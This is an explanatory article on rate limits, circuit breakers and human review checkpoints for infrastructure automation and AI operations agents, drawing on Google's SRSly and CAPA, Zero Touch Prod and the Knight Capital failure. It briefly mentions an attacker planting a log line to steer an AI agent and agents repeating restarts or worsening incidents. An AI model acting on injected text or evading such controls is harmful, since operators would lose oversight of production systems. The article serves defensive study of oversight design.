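# Limits on how fast automated agents may change infrastructure, and human review of new components

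## What a change limit and a review checkpoint are

An infrastructure agent is software that decides on and carries out changes to running computer systems. It restarts servers, edits configuration files, adds capacity when traffic rises and puts new versions of programs into service, work that operations engineers used to do by hand. A change-rate limit caps how many changes the agent may make in a set period. A synchronisation checkpoint stops the agent until people have reviewed and understood the state of the system. Both controls slow the agent down, and most of the disagreement about them is over whether the delay does more harm than it prevents.

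### From alert to change

Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent, a product that looks after systems on the Azure cloud, gives an example. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) At 3:47 in the morning, a monitoring service raises an alert about high memory use in an application called prod-api. The agent acknowledges the alert, looks for a cause, and finds that memory use has been climbing since around 1:30 and is now at 94 per cent. The deployment history shows no recent release, so a faulty new version is unlikely to be the cause. The agent also finds a record of a similar incident that a restart fixed. It proposes a restart and posts its evidence with Approve and Deny buttons. An engineer presses Approve, and the agent restarts the application, measures memory use again, finds it at 42 per cent and closes the incident. In autonomous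 mode, the agent does all this without an engineer's approval.

This example comes from a vendor and has a neat ending. A restart clears the memory without fixing whatever filled it, so the alert may well return the next night. An agent that has learned that restarts work may keep using them.

Automated server restarts existed long before language models. An engineer writes a rule, such as "when memory passes 90 per cent, restart the program", and the rule gives the same answer every time. An agent that runs on an AI model may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, depending on what its investigation finds. This lets it handle cases for which nobody wrote a rule, but also makes it harder to predict. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a reviewer can read the code that fixes a conventional controller's behaviour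 beforehand, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends on the model, its instructions and all the text it takes in during the task, which may include a log line that an attacker planted.

In *AI in SRE*, a post on Google's own operations, Google engineers Malesevic and Heiser describe AI-based systems as "not always deterministic" and see no need to replace conventional automation that already works. Here, "infrastructure agent" covers both, because both can repeat a mistake faster than a person can notice it.

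### The vocabulary of change

*Production* means the live systems that users depend on, such as prod-api, but not the copy engineers use for testing. A *change* is any action that alters production, such as a deployment, a configuration edit, a restart or a deletion. Google Cloud applies its release rules about as broadly, to program versions, configurations, database layouts, capacity and access lists. *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) attributes most outages to changes, and Google Cloud tells its incident responders to reverse a recent release unless they can rule it out as the cause. Neither source gives figures.

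The *blast radius* of a change is the part of the system it can damage if it is faulty. Google Cloud runs most of its products separately in each region, so a bad update to one region should affect only that region. But a bad update to the service that checks users' permissions in every region could affect customers in all of them.

*Progressive rollout* limits how much of a system a bad change can affect by applying each change to a small part first and extending it only while health measurements stay good. Google Cloud updates a few copies of a service, compares them with copies it hasn't updated, waits through a "bake time" to allow slow faults to appear, and then updates larger groups. The whole sequence typically takes a week.

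*Rollback* returns a system to its state before a change. Engineers usually do this by redeploying the previous version of a program, which the monitoring company Datadog detects automatically. Some changes, especially deletions, can't be reversed this way, and Microsoft's agent refuses all delete commands. Frequent change also makes rollback harder. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, warns that if dozens of changes have followed the faulty one, returning to the last good version may also remove security fixes made since then.

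*Break-glass access* is an emergency route past the normal controls, with a log of each use and a review afterwards. An engineer might need it when an outage has also taken down the tool that grants approvals. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends alarms whenever someone uses the route, in *Implement break-glass procedures*. Beekley and Bird describe a separate team at Google that asks for the reason each time. Their own team rehearses the procedure because people get worse at tasks they rarely do.

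The *change failure rate* is the share of changes that cause an incident or that engineers have to reverse or repair. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, defines it more narrowly, as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention. (DORA is a research programme on how organisations deliver software.) A disastrous restart would not count under that definition, because it is not a deployment. The rate is also a limited guide to safety because it counts a brief glitch the same as a day-long outage and doesn't show how many failures occur. Papapanagiotou and colleagues mention organisations that aim to produce up to four times as much code as they do now. If such an organisation's deployments also quadrupled and its failure rate stayed the same, it would have four times as many failures to repair.

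### What the rate limit is for

A change limit gives people time to notice a fault before it spreads widely, though it does not prevent the fault. Suppose an agent manages 1,000 servers, takes two seconds to update each, and starts to apply a faulty setting that takes half an hour to show up in the error figures. Without a limit, the agent will have updated 900 servers before anyone could notice. With a limit of 20 servers an hour, evenly spaced, it will have updated ten. If the limit is *r* servers an hour, and people take *d* hours to notice the fault and *s* hours to stop the agent, the fault reaches about *r* × (*d* + *s*) servers.

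A rate limit works without any understanding of what a change does, so it still holds when the agent, its designers and the tests were all wrong about the setting. For the same reason, it delays a good repair as much as a bad one. Under the cap above, a fleet of 1,000 servers that urgently needs a security fix would wait 50 hours. A rate limit also doesn't help when a single action does all the harm. An edit to one setting that every server shares counts as one change and fits under any cap. Progressive rollout has to handle that case by splitting up the edit.

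Rate limits also catch loops. Podala Narasimha includes among the threats from agents a repair routine that restarts or resizes a service over and over. This can happen without an attacker if the agent keeps acting on a wrong diagnosis. The paper pairs rate limits with a circuit breaker, a switch that halts the agent once its behaviour passes some threshold. In the prod-api example, such a switch might allow three restarts a night and then page an engineer.

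### What the checkpoint is for

"Synchronisation checkpoint" is not a settled industry term. In software for building agents, a checkpoint usually means saved state. TinyFish, a vendor, uses the word for the record that lets an agent pause at 2 a.m. and resume when a reviewer logs in at 9 a.m. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, instead calls for "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve a high-stakes or irreversible action. The nearest match to the sense needed here is in the *Human Checkpoints* page of a small open-source project. Under the settings described there, agents stop at the start of every planning period and take on no new work until people have reviewed the plan.

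Here a synchronisation checkpoint means a stop that lasts until people have reviewed and understood the current state of the system, including the effect of changes that nobody examined one by one. The stop comes after a set time or number of changes, or before something new enters production.

One purpose of the stop is to bring in human judgement where past measurements are a poor guide, as they are for a *novel component*. A novel component is a service, dependency, tool or type of action that has not run in this production system before, or that falls outside what people previously reviewed. One example is a payment library that none of the company's services has loaded yet. The alarms and thresholds around it come from experience with other software, so normal readings are weaker evidence than usual that it is working properly.

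The other purpose is to keep people's knowledge of the system current. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) describes what he fears will happen without it. Agents handle routine incidents well, but then try to repair one that is too complex for them and make it worse. People then have to untangle the original fault and the agents' changes together, perhaps while the agents are still making more. This is a forecast by one experienced writer on software failures. A checkpoint would not prevent such an incident, but people would have seen the system recently when it began.

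Sources disagree about whether that knowledge is worth maintaining. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that cannot scale, and want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies while agents operate the systems. IMDA tells organisations to maintain their staff's tradecraft. RISE, a Swedish research institute, takes a middle position, saying that people need not approve every small step but must be able to understand what happened and step in at the right moment. Even in Google's design, the agent passes a case outside its safe limits to an engineer, along with the full history of its investigation. The disagreement is therefore about whether an engineer can learn enough from that history during an outage or must already know the system.

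### Two controls that resemble them

A *concurrency limit* caps how many changes may be in progress at once. *ARBITER* (2026) describes a repair system for Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. The checks that a repair must pass before it starts include one for other interventions already under way. Google Cloud forbids simultaneous updates to locations that belong to different stages of a rollout. Such rules keep changes from interfering with one another and leave enough healthy machines running, but they don't limit the total number of changes. For example, an agent that may restart only one server at a time can still restart 360 in an hour if each restart takes ten seconds.

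An *approval gate* makes a single change wait until a person approves it. The Approve button in the prod-api example is one, and Microsoft lets only designated administrators press it. At Google, according to Beekley and Bird, an engineer who needs an unusual command sends it to a colleague with a justification, and if the colleague approves, the engineer may run that command once. Each approver judges only one change at a time, so if four people approve five restarts each, the system may end up in a state that none of them has looked at.

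Approval gates also weaken over time. AWS warns in *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent for two to four weeks, then let it take the actions they consistently approve without asking. It recommends requiring approval for production incidents, but a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode, so there is no approval gate unless someone changes the setting.

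The table applies all four controls to the same job, an update to 1,000 servers.

| Control | Example of the rule | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Change-rate limit | At most 20 servers an hour | A fault that stays hidden for days reaches hundreds of servers |
| Concurrency limit | At most five servers at once | The agent finishes all 1,000 before anyone notices a fault |
| Approval gate | An engineer approves the update before it starts | Nobody looks again once it is under way |
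| Synchronisation checkpoint | After 200 servers, the agent stops until the team has reviewed the system | A fast fault damages the first 200 |

### Where designs differ

A change limit has to specify what it counts, the period it covers and where it applies. It can count actions, machines or a share of the fleet. One command that touches 500 servers uses one unit of a limit on actions, but 500 units of a limit on machines. A cap of 20 changes per clock hour permits 20 at 2:59 and 20 more at 3:00, which a cap of 20 over any rolling 60 minutes would not. If the cap applies to each agent separately, ten agents can make ten times as many changes to the same service as one agent can. Limits can also depend on the time of day. Google Cloud starts no new stage of a rollout outside the working hours of the team in charge, so that a fault is more likely to appear while someone is there to see it.

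Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is the easiest way to enforce it, but also the weakest. Podala Narasimha wants every control to hold even if an attacker has completely taken over the agent, and gives the example of a rule inside Kubernetes that rejects any agent's request to delete a workload or cut it to zero copies. Google also enforces its rate limits in a layer between the agent and the machines.

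The hard choice in designing a review checkpoint is what counts as new. A list of known components is easy to check, but it misses familiar tools used in unfamiliar ways. If the agent classifies its own changes, it decides when the checkpoint applies to it. Google Cloud requires an approved design document for "major" changes, which leaves people to decide what is major, and it asks for a new review if an engineer substantially alters code after approval.

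Google Cloud requires the reviewer to be someone other than the change's author. Having enough reviewers matters as much as having independent ones. *Review capacity* is the number of changes that the available people can examine properly in a given period, so three engineers who can each study ten changes a day have a capacity of 30 a day. If a checkpoint sends them 300 a day, they will approve changes they haven't properly examined. IMDA suggests watching for this by measuring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

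Emergencies put the most strain on all these rules. If no reviewer is awake, the agent can wait, go ahead or call a substitute. AWS lists approval steps with no time limit or fallback among common mistakes, since the agent may stall indefinitely. AWS also warns, in *Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, that teams bypass heavy procedures for urgent changes and end up with an informal process that leaves no record. That warning concerns changes to the agents themselves, but the temptation is the same for any urgent repair. Break-glass access gives teams a legitimate way to bypass the usual procedures. When the agent itself is causing the damage, people need a way to tighten the controls at once. Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress and blocks new ones.

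## Google's limits on its own data-centre automation

Google's data centres depend on software that repairs, installs and retires machines. Google attributes its "strong bias toward automation" partly to the planet-wide scale of its services. At a conference in March 2018, Google engineers Perot and Schulman presented *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, which described two accidents with such software and the service Google had built to check the software's actions.

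### Two accidents

In one accident, an engineer wanted to erase the disks of a single rack of machines in the content delivery network, which keeps copies of popular material close to users. A bug made the query that selected the machines match every machine in that network, and the automation sent them all to have their disks erased. Users' queries slowed, Google's internal network became congested, and engineers spent two days cleaning up by hand.

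The other accident involved tunnelling load balancers, the dedicated switches that carried all traffic entering the data centres at the time. Engineers had a small script for sending retired switches to be decommissioned. When the data it relied on changed, the script began to match every load balancer as retired and sent them all to be decommissioned. Users noticed nothing because the change never reached the switches themselves, which kept carrying traffic, an outcome Perot and Schulman attribute to luck.

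A faulty query and an outdated script are very different causes, but in both cases the automation correctly carried out a harmful instruction, at full speed, on an entire class of machines. Perot and Schulman argue that putting a safeguard around the automation is easier than fixing everything that uses it.

### SRSly

Google's safeguard is SRSly (short for "Are you serious?"), a service that dates from 2009. Before automation acts on a machine, it calls Check(Entity, Intent). Entity is what the change will affect, such as one load balancer, and Intent is the planned action, such as a reboot or decommissioning. SRSly gathers data about the entity, finds and evaluates the constraints that apply, and returns a yes or no with a reason. A single failed constraint blocks the change. If all of them pass, SRSly records the approval so that it can enforce limits such as four changes an hour.

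There are five kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Google's example | What SRSly needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Decommission at most 1% of a data centre's tunnelling load balancers per hour | Approvals in the past hour |
| Concurrency limit | Reboot at most 5% of a data centre's content-delivery machines at once | Reboots still in progress |
| Sanity or policy check | Reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it | The machine's present state |
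| Service health check | Don't affect Web Search if its on-call engineer has had a recent page | Recent alerts |
| Automatic braking | Stop upgrading rack switches if recent upgrades broke some | Results of earlier approvals |

Rate and concurrency limits need little more than counting, but a sanity check can prevent more damage. A rule that only idle machines may go to disk erasure would have stopped the content-delivery accident at the first busy machine, whereas a rate limit would have let some busy machines through to erasure. However, someone has to think of the rule beforehand. Automatic braking doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of an accident, but it works only when damage shows up quickly, which didn't happen in the load-balancer accident.

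Perot and Schulman advise engineers to consult each service's reliability targets when choosing limits. (The same targets underlie the error budgets that some companies use to decide when to halt releases.) Engineers can also override the limits, for example to install a new kernel faster than usual to close a security hole, or to prevent extra disruption during a demonstration. An override can force an approval or a rejection, switch off a constraint or change its numbers. It applies only to particular entities or actions, and it expires automatically after a maximum duration. Without the expiry, a forgotten exception for one urgent patch might still be in force a year later when another script goes wrong.

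A bad edit to SRSly's configuration could make it approve or block everything. To limit this risk, Google tests which constraints each request triggers, splits the service into separate parts, updates them slowly and keeps an emergency button. Perot and Schulman's diagram of enforcement also includes a certificate from SRSly, so the system that carries out a change can apparently reject a caller that never requested a check.

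Perot and Schulman say that SRSly has prevented many outages, but they give no count or list. Twitter built a similar service for its own clusters and also gives no figures, though it claims a drastic fall in incidents that affected the site. Most of its earlier problems arose when an operator took a machine out of service without knowing that a colleague was already removing another, or started work on a cluster during a rolling reboot. Some of these clusters kept *n* copies of their data and could safely lose *n* − 1 machines, so two operations that were each safe alone could together remove too many machines. Under the new service, an operator requests maintenance on a list of machines, and the service returns those the cluster can spare.

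### How much damage a rate limit allows

The estimate of damage in the previous section, *r* × (*d* + *s*), assumed evenly spaced changes. A limit that permits bursts needs one more term. Picture the limit as a store of permits, one of which each change uses up. The store holds at most *b* permits, the burst allowance, and refills at *r* permits an hour. Suppose a fault begins at time zero, people take *d* hours to detect it, and they need another *s* hours to stop the automation. At time zero the store holds at most *b* permits. Over the next *d* + *s* hours it gains at most *r* × (*d* + *s*) more. The automation can't use permits that never existed, so

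changes made ≤ *b* + *r* × (*d* + *s*).

If each change can destroy at most one unit, the same expression caps the number of units lost.

In a data centre with 400 load balancers, Google's example limit of 1% an hour allows a rate of four an hour. If the automation may use a whole hour's allowance at once, the burst is also four. If two hours pass before someone detects the fault and halts the script, at most 4 + 4 × 2 = 12 load balancers are lost, or 3% of the total. Without a limit, all 400 could be lost in minutes.

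Lowering the limit to 0.5% an hour halves the loss to six, but it also doubles the time legitimate work takes. Replacing all 400 takes about four days at 1% an hour and more than eight at 0.5%. Faster detection reduces the loss without slowing routine work. If people catch and stop the fault in one hour instead of two, the loss falls from 12 to eight.

Because the limit applies per data centre, its effect also depends on how the machines are distributed. If the 400 load balancers were split evenly among ten data centres, one per cent of the 40 in each would be less than one machine. Rounding down would therefore prevent any from being retired. Rounding up would allow one retirement per hour in each data centre, or ten an hour in all, and raise the two-hour bound from 12 to 30.

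The bound fails when one change affects many units, as an edit to a shared setting does. The loss is then at most *u* × (*b* + *r* × (*d* + *s*)), where *u* is the largest number of units that one change can affect. A rate limit doesn't reduce *u*, so engineers have to reduce it by dividing the system into parts that don't share settings or controllers.

The bound is also of little use when damage appears late. With the figures above, it reaches 400 after 99 hours. This could have happened in the load-balancer accident, since traffic kept flowing and error measurements showed no problem. A 1% limit would have stretched the script's work from minutes to about four days, but the script would still have finished if nobody had looked at the list in that time. Someone watching the queue might have noticed the problem, because it is unusual for several hundred load balancers to be waiting to retire.

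### One capacity expansion through CAPA

Google applies the same idea to its cluster networks, which connect the servers within a data centre to one another and to the outside. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes the "containment and prevention architecture" that Google built for them. It has three layers. The top layer holds the software that plans and schedules work, such as upgrades and repairs. The bottom layer is the network itself, with its switches and the controllers that direct traffic. A regulation layer sits between them and is the only one with access to the commands that change the network.

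The regulation layer handles frequent changes. An average cluster network needs a hardware repair every 35 minutes, new controller software every two weeks and new switch software every four. Capacity expansions and contractions happen only once every 3.6 months, but an expansion goes through all of CAPA's main checks.

The process starts with a forecast that one cluster network will need more capacity on its links to the wide-area network, which connects Google's data centres. Planning software works out which fibres and other parts to add. Once a person has approved the purchase, the software orders them. When they arrive, technicians connect and test the new links on spare ports, so they don't have to touch any cable that carries live traffic.

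The new links stay idle until the software reconfigures the controllers. Google divides each cluster's outside links into four groups, called trunks, each with its own power, cooling and controller. The software works on one trunk at a time. Before changing the first, it sends the regulation layer a Drain() request to move that trunk's traffic onto the other three.

The regulation layer checks that the software has permission to drain this trunk. It then checks the request against fleet-wide rate limits and runs a health check, which includes whether the remaining links could carry the traffic. If they couldn't, the request waits. Otherwise the layer drains the trunk in small steps and keeps measuring. If packets start to go missing during the drain, it can put the traffic back automatically.

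Once the trunk is empty, the software sends the new configuration, which goes through the same permission, rate and health checks. If the configuration is faulty, it affects a trunk that carries no traffic. The software then sends Undrain() to bring the traffic back and repeats the process on the second trunk. At the time of the paper, automatic rollback covered only drains still under way. Reversing a finished drain or a bad configuration required other means.

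Draining also works as a concurrency limit. Google builds most parts of these networks from four independent sections, three of which can carry the full load, so one section at a time may be out of service. If a software upgrade has already drained one trunk, the expansion has to wait until that trunk is back in service. A broken switch also uses up spare capacity, so planned work pauses automatically when hardware fails. Spare capacity is a better basis for the limit than the number of changes in progress, because it reflects whether users have enough working links. Liu and colleagues know of no other concurrency limit that applies to every kind of operation.

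### Setting the limits, and the danger of a logjam

Engineering and operations teams agree on separate rate limits for each kind of use. Liu and colleagues add in an earlier draft of their paper that senior members of those teams review the limits. One example policy lets at most *N* clusters expand at the same time and requires 15 minutes between operations on successive trunks in a cluster, so at most *N* clusters can lose a quarter of their outside capacity in any 15 minutes. Expanding a cluster with four trunks involves three of these gaps and so takes at least 45 minutes. The paper gives no value for *N*, but if it were five, expanding 100 clusters would take at least 15 hours.

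Every request must satisfy the limits at each level of the network: a small block of switches, the cluster, the zone, the region and the whole world. A faulty program therefore can't get around the limits by spreading its changes thinly over many clusters.

Liu and colleagues warn that strict rate limiting can create a backlog of updates that the business urgently needs. Operators have to run some operations at the same time to keep up. CAPA therefore lets operations overlap as long as enough capacity remains, and keeps all the limits in one place where people can adjust them. Teams still disagree about whether to favour safety or speed, but they can debate one set of numbers instead of the code of dozens of programs.

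This makes the trade-off easier to manage but doesn't improve it, as the paper acknowledges. Liu and colleagues also don't evaluate how much CAPA slows updates. They don't report how long updates waited before and after CAPA, or whether an urgent fix ever arrived late because of it. This is the paper's most serious gap for anyone deciding how strict to make a limit.

CAPA can block work indefinitely. For example, a program that requests two drains at once, assuming it will get both together, may end up waiting on itself and holding up other programs until a person steps in. Customers have also complained when a drain displaced small amounts of low-priority traffic.

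The rules have exceptions. The switch at the top of a rack serves only a few machines, and many racks have no second switch to take over, so engineers may reconfigure it without draining it first. They must still drain it before removing it permanently. In a large outage, the regulation layer may be unreachable because it depends on services that need the network. Google keeps separate break-glass tools for this and tests them regularly on a small scale, because rarely used tools are more likely to contain undiscovered bugs.

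### What CAPA stopped and what got through

CAPA contained one incident that closely resembles the disk-erasure accident. A bug in the network-modelling software changed the intended settings for every cluster in the world. Automation detected that the actual settings no longer matched the model and started a huge number of operations to reconfigure all the switches. CAPA allowed only a few to proceed, and only on equipment that carried no traffic. It also raised an alert about the unusual backlog. A rate limit on the load-balancer script would have produced a similar clue.

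Another incident closely resembles the load-balancer accident. A bug caused a program to list top-of-rack switches in several blocks for removal, when only one block was planned. Several planning systems passed the list along, but the regulation layer rejected it because some of the switches were still carrying traffic. A limit of 1% an hour would have allowed some of them to be removed before anyone reacted, whereas the requirement to drain traffic from switches before removal protected those in use from the start.

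Google had a large outage in 2019. The company had separated its switches and network controllers by location, but one job scheduler managed the controllers of several locations. A reconfiguration meant for one scheduler set off a chain of failures that took down the controllers in a large number of zones. A limit on the number of changes would not have helped, because a single change started the failures. According to Liu and colleagues, proper separation would have confined the outage to one cluster.

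Undetected damage is just as hard to contain with a rate limit. In another incident, a mistake in a floor plan assigned new racks to the wrong data centre. One program tried to correct the records by deleting the entries for existing switches and adding them back. Between those steps, a second program decommissioned a large number of live switches. The monitoring system reported no lost packets because its test programs ran on machines behind those switches and had gone down with them. In the formula above, *d* had no upper limit. Liu and colleagues concede that slower updates would not have prevented this outage, and say that a check for drained switches would have.

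In a third case, one program changed settings that two parts of the network had to share, and an unrelated program later delivered the new settings to only one part. The switches fell back to spreading traffic evenly over links of unequal speed. Nobody noticed until the update had reached enough of the network to overload the slower links. CAPA was monitoring capacity, but its calculation didn't account for this way of spreading traffic.

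CAPA can't control what technicians do by hand, and they once disconnected live links during a capacity expansion. CAPA's own code has also failed. A bug in how draining interacted with routing caused bursts of packet loss for seven minutes, and the rate limit helped keep that outage small. This may be the best argument for having a simple count-based limit beneath more sophisticated checks, since it still works when those checks fail.

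### The figures behind CAPA

At least 58% of Google's cluster network outages since 2018 came from management operations, the deliberate changes that CAPA regulates. This gives some support to the common claim that changes cause most outages, at least in one company's networks. The other figures are for "bad fabric incidents", in which a cluster network loses at least 5% of test packets for at least five minutes. Liu and colleagues count only the incidents triggered by an operation, divide by the number of switches in the fleet at the start of each year, and scale the results so that 2018 equals 1.

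| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1.00 | 2.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Total duration | 1.00 | 5.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

In the paper's headline comparison of the first and last columns, the incident rate fell by 73% and cumulative duration by 82%. Dividing by fleet size makes sense, since more switches mean more operations and more chances of failure. Starting from 2018 is also more conservative than starting from 2019, which would have shown falls of about 89% in the incident rate and 97% in duration. But the 2019 spike is largely due to the outage described above, which accounts for 73% of the duration over all five years. Because a single event can dominate these totals, they are weak evidence of a trend. Both measures also got worse between 2021 and 2022.

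A comparison of this kind can show that outages became rarer and shorter and that the improvement lasted for three years, but not how much of the improvement came from CAPA. There was no similar network without CAPA to compare with, and Google introduced CAPA's features gradually over several years, so no clear date separates before from after. A company that has just had a very bad outage is also likely to become more careful in many ways at once. Liu and colleagues reply that CAPA was Google's only investment in hardening the network against faulty operations, but they also call it the "primary" investment in reliability, which implies that there were others.

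The system's builders accept that they can't prove causation and explain why they ran no controlled trial. Customers would not tolerate one, and it would have to run for years to give a sound answer because a few outages are far worse than the rest. Both reasons are persuasive, but they also mean that the builders are judging their own work and that outside researchers can't easily repeat the analysis.

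The team also reviewed every outage from 2018 to 2022 that began with an operation and produced a bad fabric incident. They judged that in 84% of these, CAPA's mechanisms either had prevented or reduced the outage or would have done so. The paper gives only percentages, but the smallest number of outages that fits them all is 19, 16 of which would make up the 84%. If that is the true number, changing the verdict on one outage would change the result by about five percentage points.

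Google also added some of CAPA's features in response to these same outages, so the present design should be expected to handle many of them. For instance, after a faulty update disabled a large number of switches, Google began to require a drain before such updates. The 84% rests on more than opinion, because engineers must eventually recreate each outage in a test environment to confirm that the new feature works. But it measures how well Google has covered old failures, and according to the paper, newer outages are nearly always unique and hard to prevent with simple principles.

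The evidence for rate limits alone is weaker still. Liu and colleagues credit "rate limiting, monitoring, and fail stop" together with addressing 74% of the outages, and protected capacity with addressing 47%. Several mechanisms can apply to one outage. Some rate limiting was already in place during most of these outages, but the network deteriorated slowly, within the limits, until it failed. Google mostly added a way to notice the deterioration and stop.

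### Forcing every change through a checked route

An engineer who logs in to a server and types a command bypasses any checks that apply only to automation. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes the rule Google wants to use to close this gap. Every change to production must be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made through an audited break-glass route. The rule is meant to prevent ordinary mistakes, such as mistyping a cluster name, pasting a command into the wrong window, or running a hasty clean-up script that deletes data on every machine because of a misplaced wildcard.

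They support the rule with arithmetic. If each of *n* people with access has a probability *p* of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 1.4% for a team of 14 and over 75% for the 1,400 engineers who might look after 100 services. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the formula treats the mistakes as independent. Independence would be a poor assumption for 1,400 copies of one agent, which may all make the same mistake on the same day.

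Google enforces the rule with safe proxies, programs that stand between engineers and the machines. To stop a program on Borg, the system that assigns Google's programs to machines, an engineer sends the command to a proxy, which logs it and checks whether she belongs to a group that may use it. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits until someone from a second group approves it. The proxy then runs the command and returns the output. The server refuses direct connections from her except in a "break-glass" emergency. A proxy can also limit how quickly machines restart, whether the commands come from people or from automation.

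According to Google's case study of safe proxies, they cost money to maintain, and an error in their rules can let through the wrong command. A proxy that goes down blocks everyone who relies on it, so Google runs several copies. Engineers also dislike losing direct access.

Czapiński and Wolafka estimate that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages within its scope. To produce the estimate, Google classified a sample of its written outage reviews and extrapolated to the rest. The result doesn't contradict CAPA's 84%, which covers only outages that operations caused in one kind of network, whereas Zero Touch Prod's figure covers an evidently much more mixed set of outages. Czapiński and Wolafka also say that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system, but they publish neither amount.

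They concede that automation also makes mistakes but argue that these are easier to deal with, because engineers have to fix a program only once, whereas people join and leave teams all the time. The argument is stronger for a fixed script than for an agent built on an AI model, whose behaviour is harder to predict.

In a document updated in June 2026, Google still presents Zero Touch Prod as a goal, with a register of approved exceptions for services that don't yet meet it. For the most critical services, even emergency access needs a second person's approval, except when Google's engineers are locked out of their own systems and can't get in by normal means. For such lockouts, Google keeps keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything people do with them.

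Much of Google's automation makes its changes through a single system, Annealing, which Palatin and Beyer describe in *Prodspec and Annealing*. Engineers describe the state that a service should be in, such as which version of a program should run where. Annealing repeatedly compares production with this description and makes the changes needed to match it, hundreds per second across Google. Because all changes to a service pass through Annealing, it can cap the updates to one program even when several people and processes request them in parallel. Other checks hold back changes on weekends, during an alert, or when they would cut capacity below recent peak use.

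A failed check delays a change without cancelling it. While the change waits, Annealing keeps reading the latest description, which makes a rate limit more useful. Suppose a faulty setting has reached 12 of 400 machines when an engineer notices and corrects the description. The other 388 machines never receive the faulty setting, and Annealing corrects the 12 as the rate limit allows. If the change was a deletion, however, it may be impossible to reverse.

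For that reason, Annealing treats removals differently. Many users wanted it to remove anything that disappeared from the description. Google generally refuses, because a program that read only half of a configuration file would appear to request the deletion of everything in the other half. Engineers must explicitly mark each item for removal. This is a nuisance, but Palatin and Beyer say it has prevented many accidental removals.

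An early version of Annealing compared everything in a service, applied the changes that were ready, and waited for all of them to finish before starting again, so one long update could delay others for hours. Palatin and Beyer call this "unbearably slow" and say that changes should start within minutes. The current version handles each item separately.

People usually approve the description when it changes, and Palatin and Beyer have found that further manual approval "rarely brings anything useful". They reserve it for especially critical changes, such as data deletion, and keep those requests rare so that approvers don't become numb to them. Neither Annealing nor CAPA, as their builders describe them, includes a regular point at which people review everything that has changed.

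## Trading algorithms: Knight Capital and the limits written into law

Google set its own limits and can loosen them, but US and European law requires firms that trade securities by computer to limit what their trading systems can do. The American rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in a morning.

### One server out of eight

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues.

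Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight's programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would start the new function on servers that had the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

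By then Power Peg no longer worked properly. It originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the SMARS code and didn't retest Power Peg.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody else checked the deployment, and no written procedure required a check. Installing in stages did not reveal the mistake, presumably because orders for the new programme began to arrive only on 1 August.

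When the market opened that day, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own.

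Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show it, so whoever was watching had to know it already.

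Staff then tried to fix the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The earlier version still contained Power Peg, so the rollback caused more parent orders to set off the faulty function.

The SEC judged that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. That is plausible if a second technician had compared all eight servers. A reviewer who read only the new code could have approved it without discovering the missed server. The SEC also faulted Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

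### What the law requires

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

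The European Union's equivalent is more specific about how to control an algorithm. Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires one control that slows a system down and another that stops it. The first is a maximum message limit, which prevents a firm from sending too many new orders, amendments and cancellations. The second is a throttle that counts how many times a trading strategy has been applied and, after a preset number of repeated executions, disables the system until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

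This throttle is the nearest legal counterpart to a synchronisation checkpoint after a set number of changes. But Article 15 doesn't specify what the staff member must find out before switching the system back on. The throttle does no more than pause the system if a firm's procedure is to glance at a screen and press a button.

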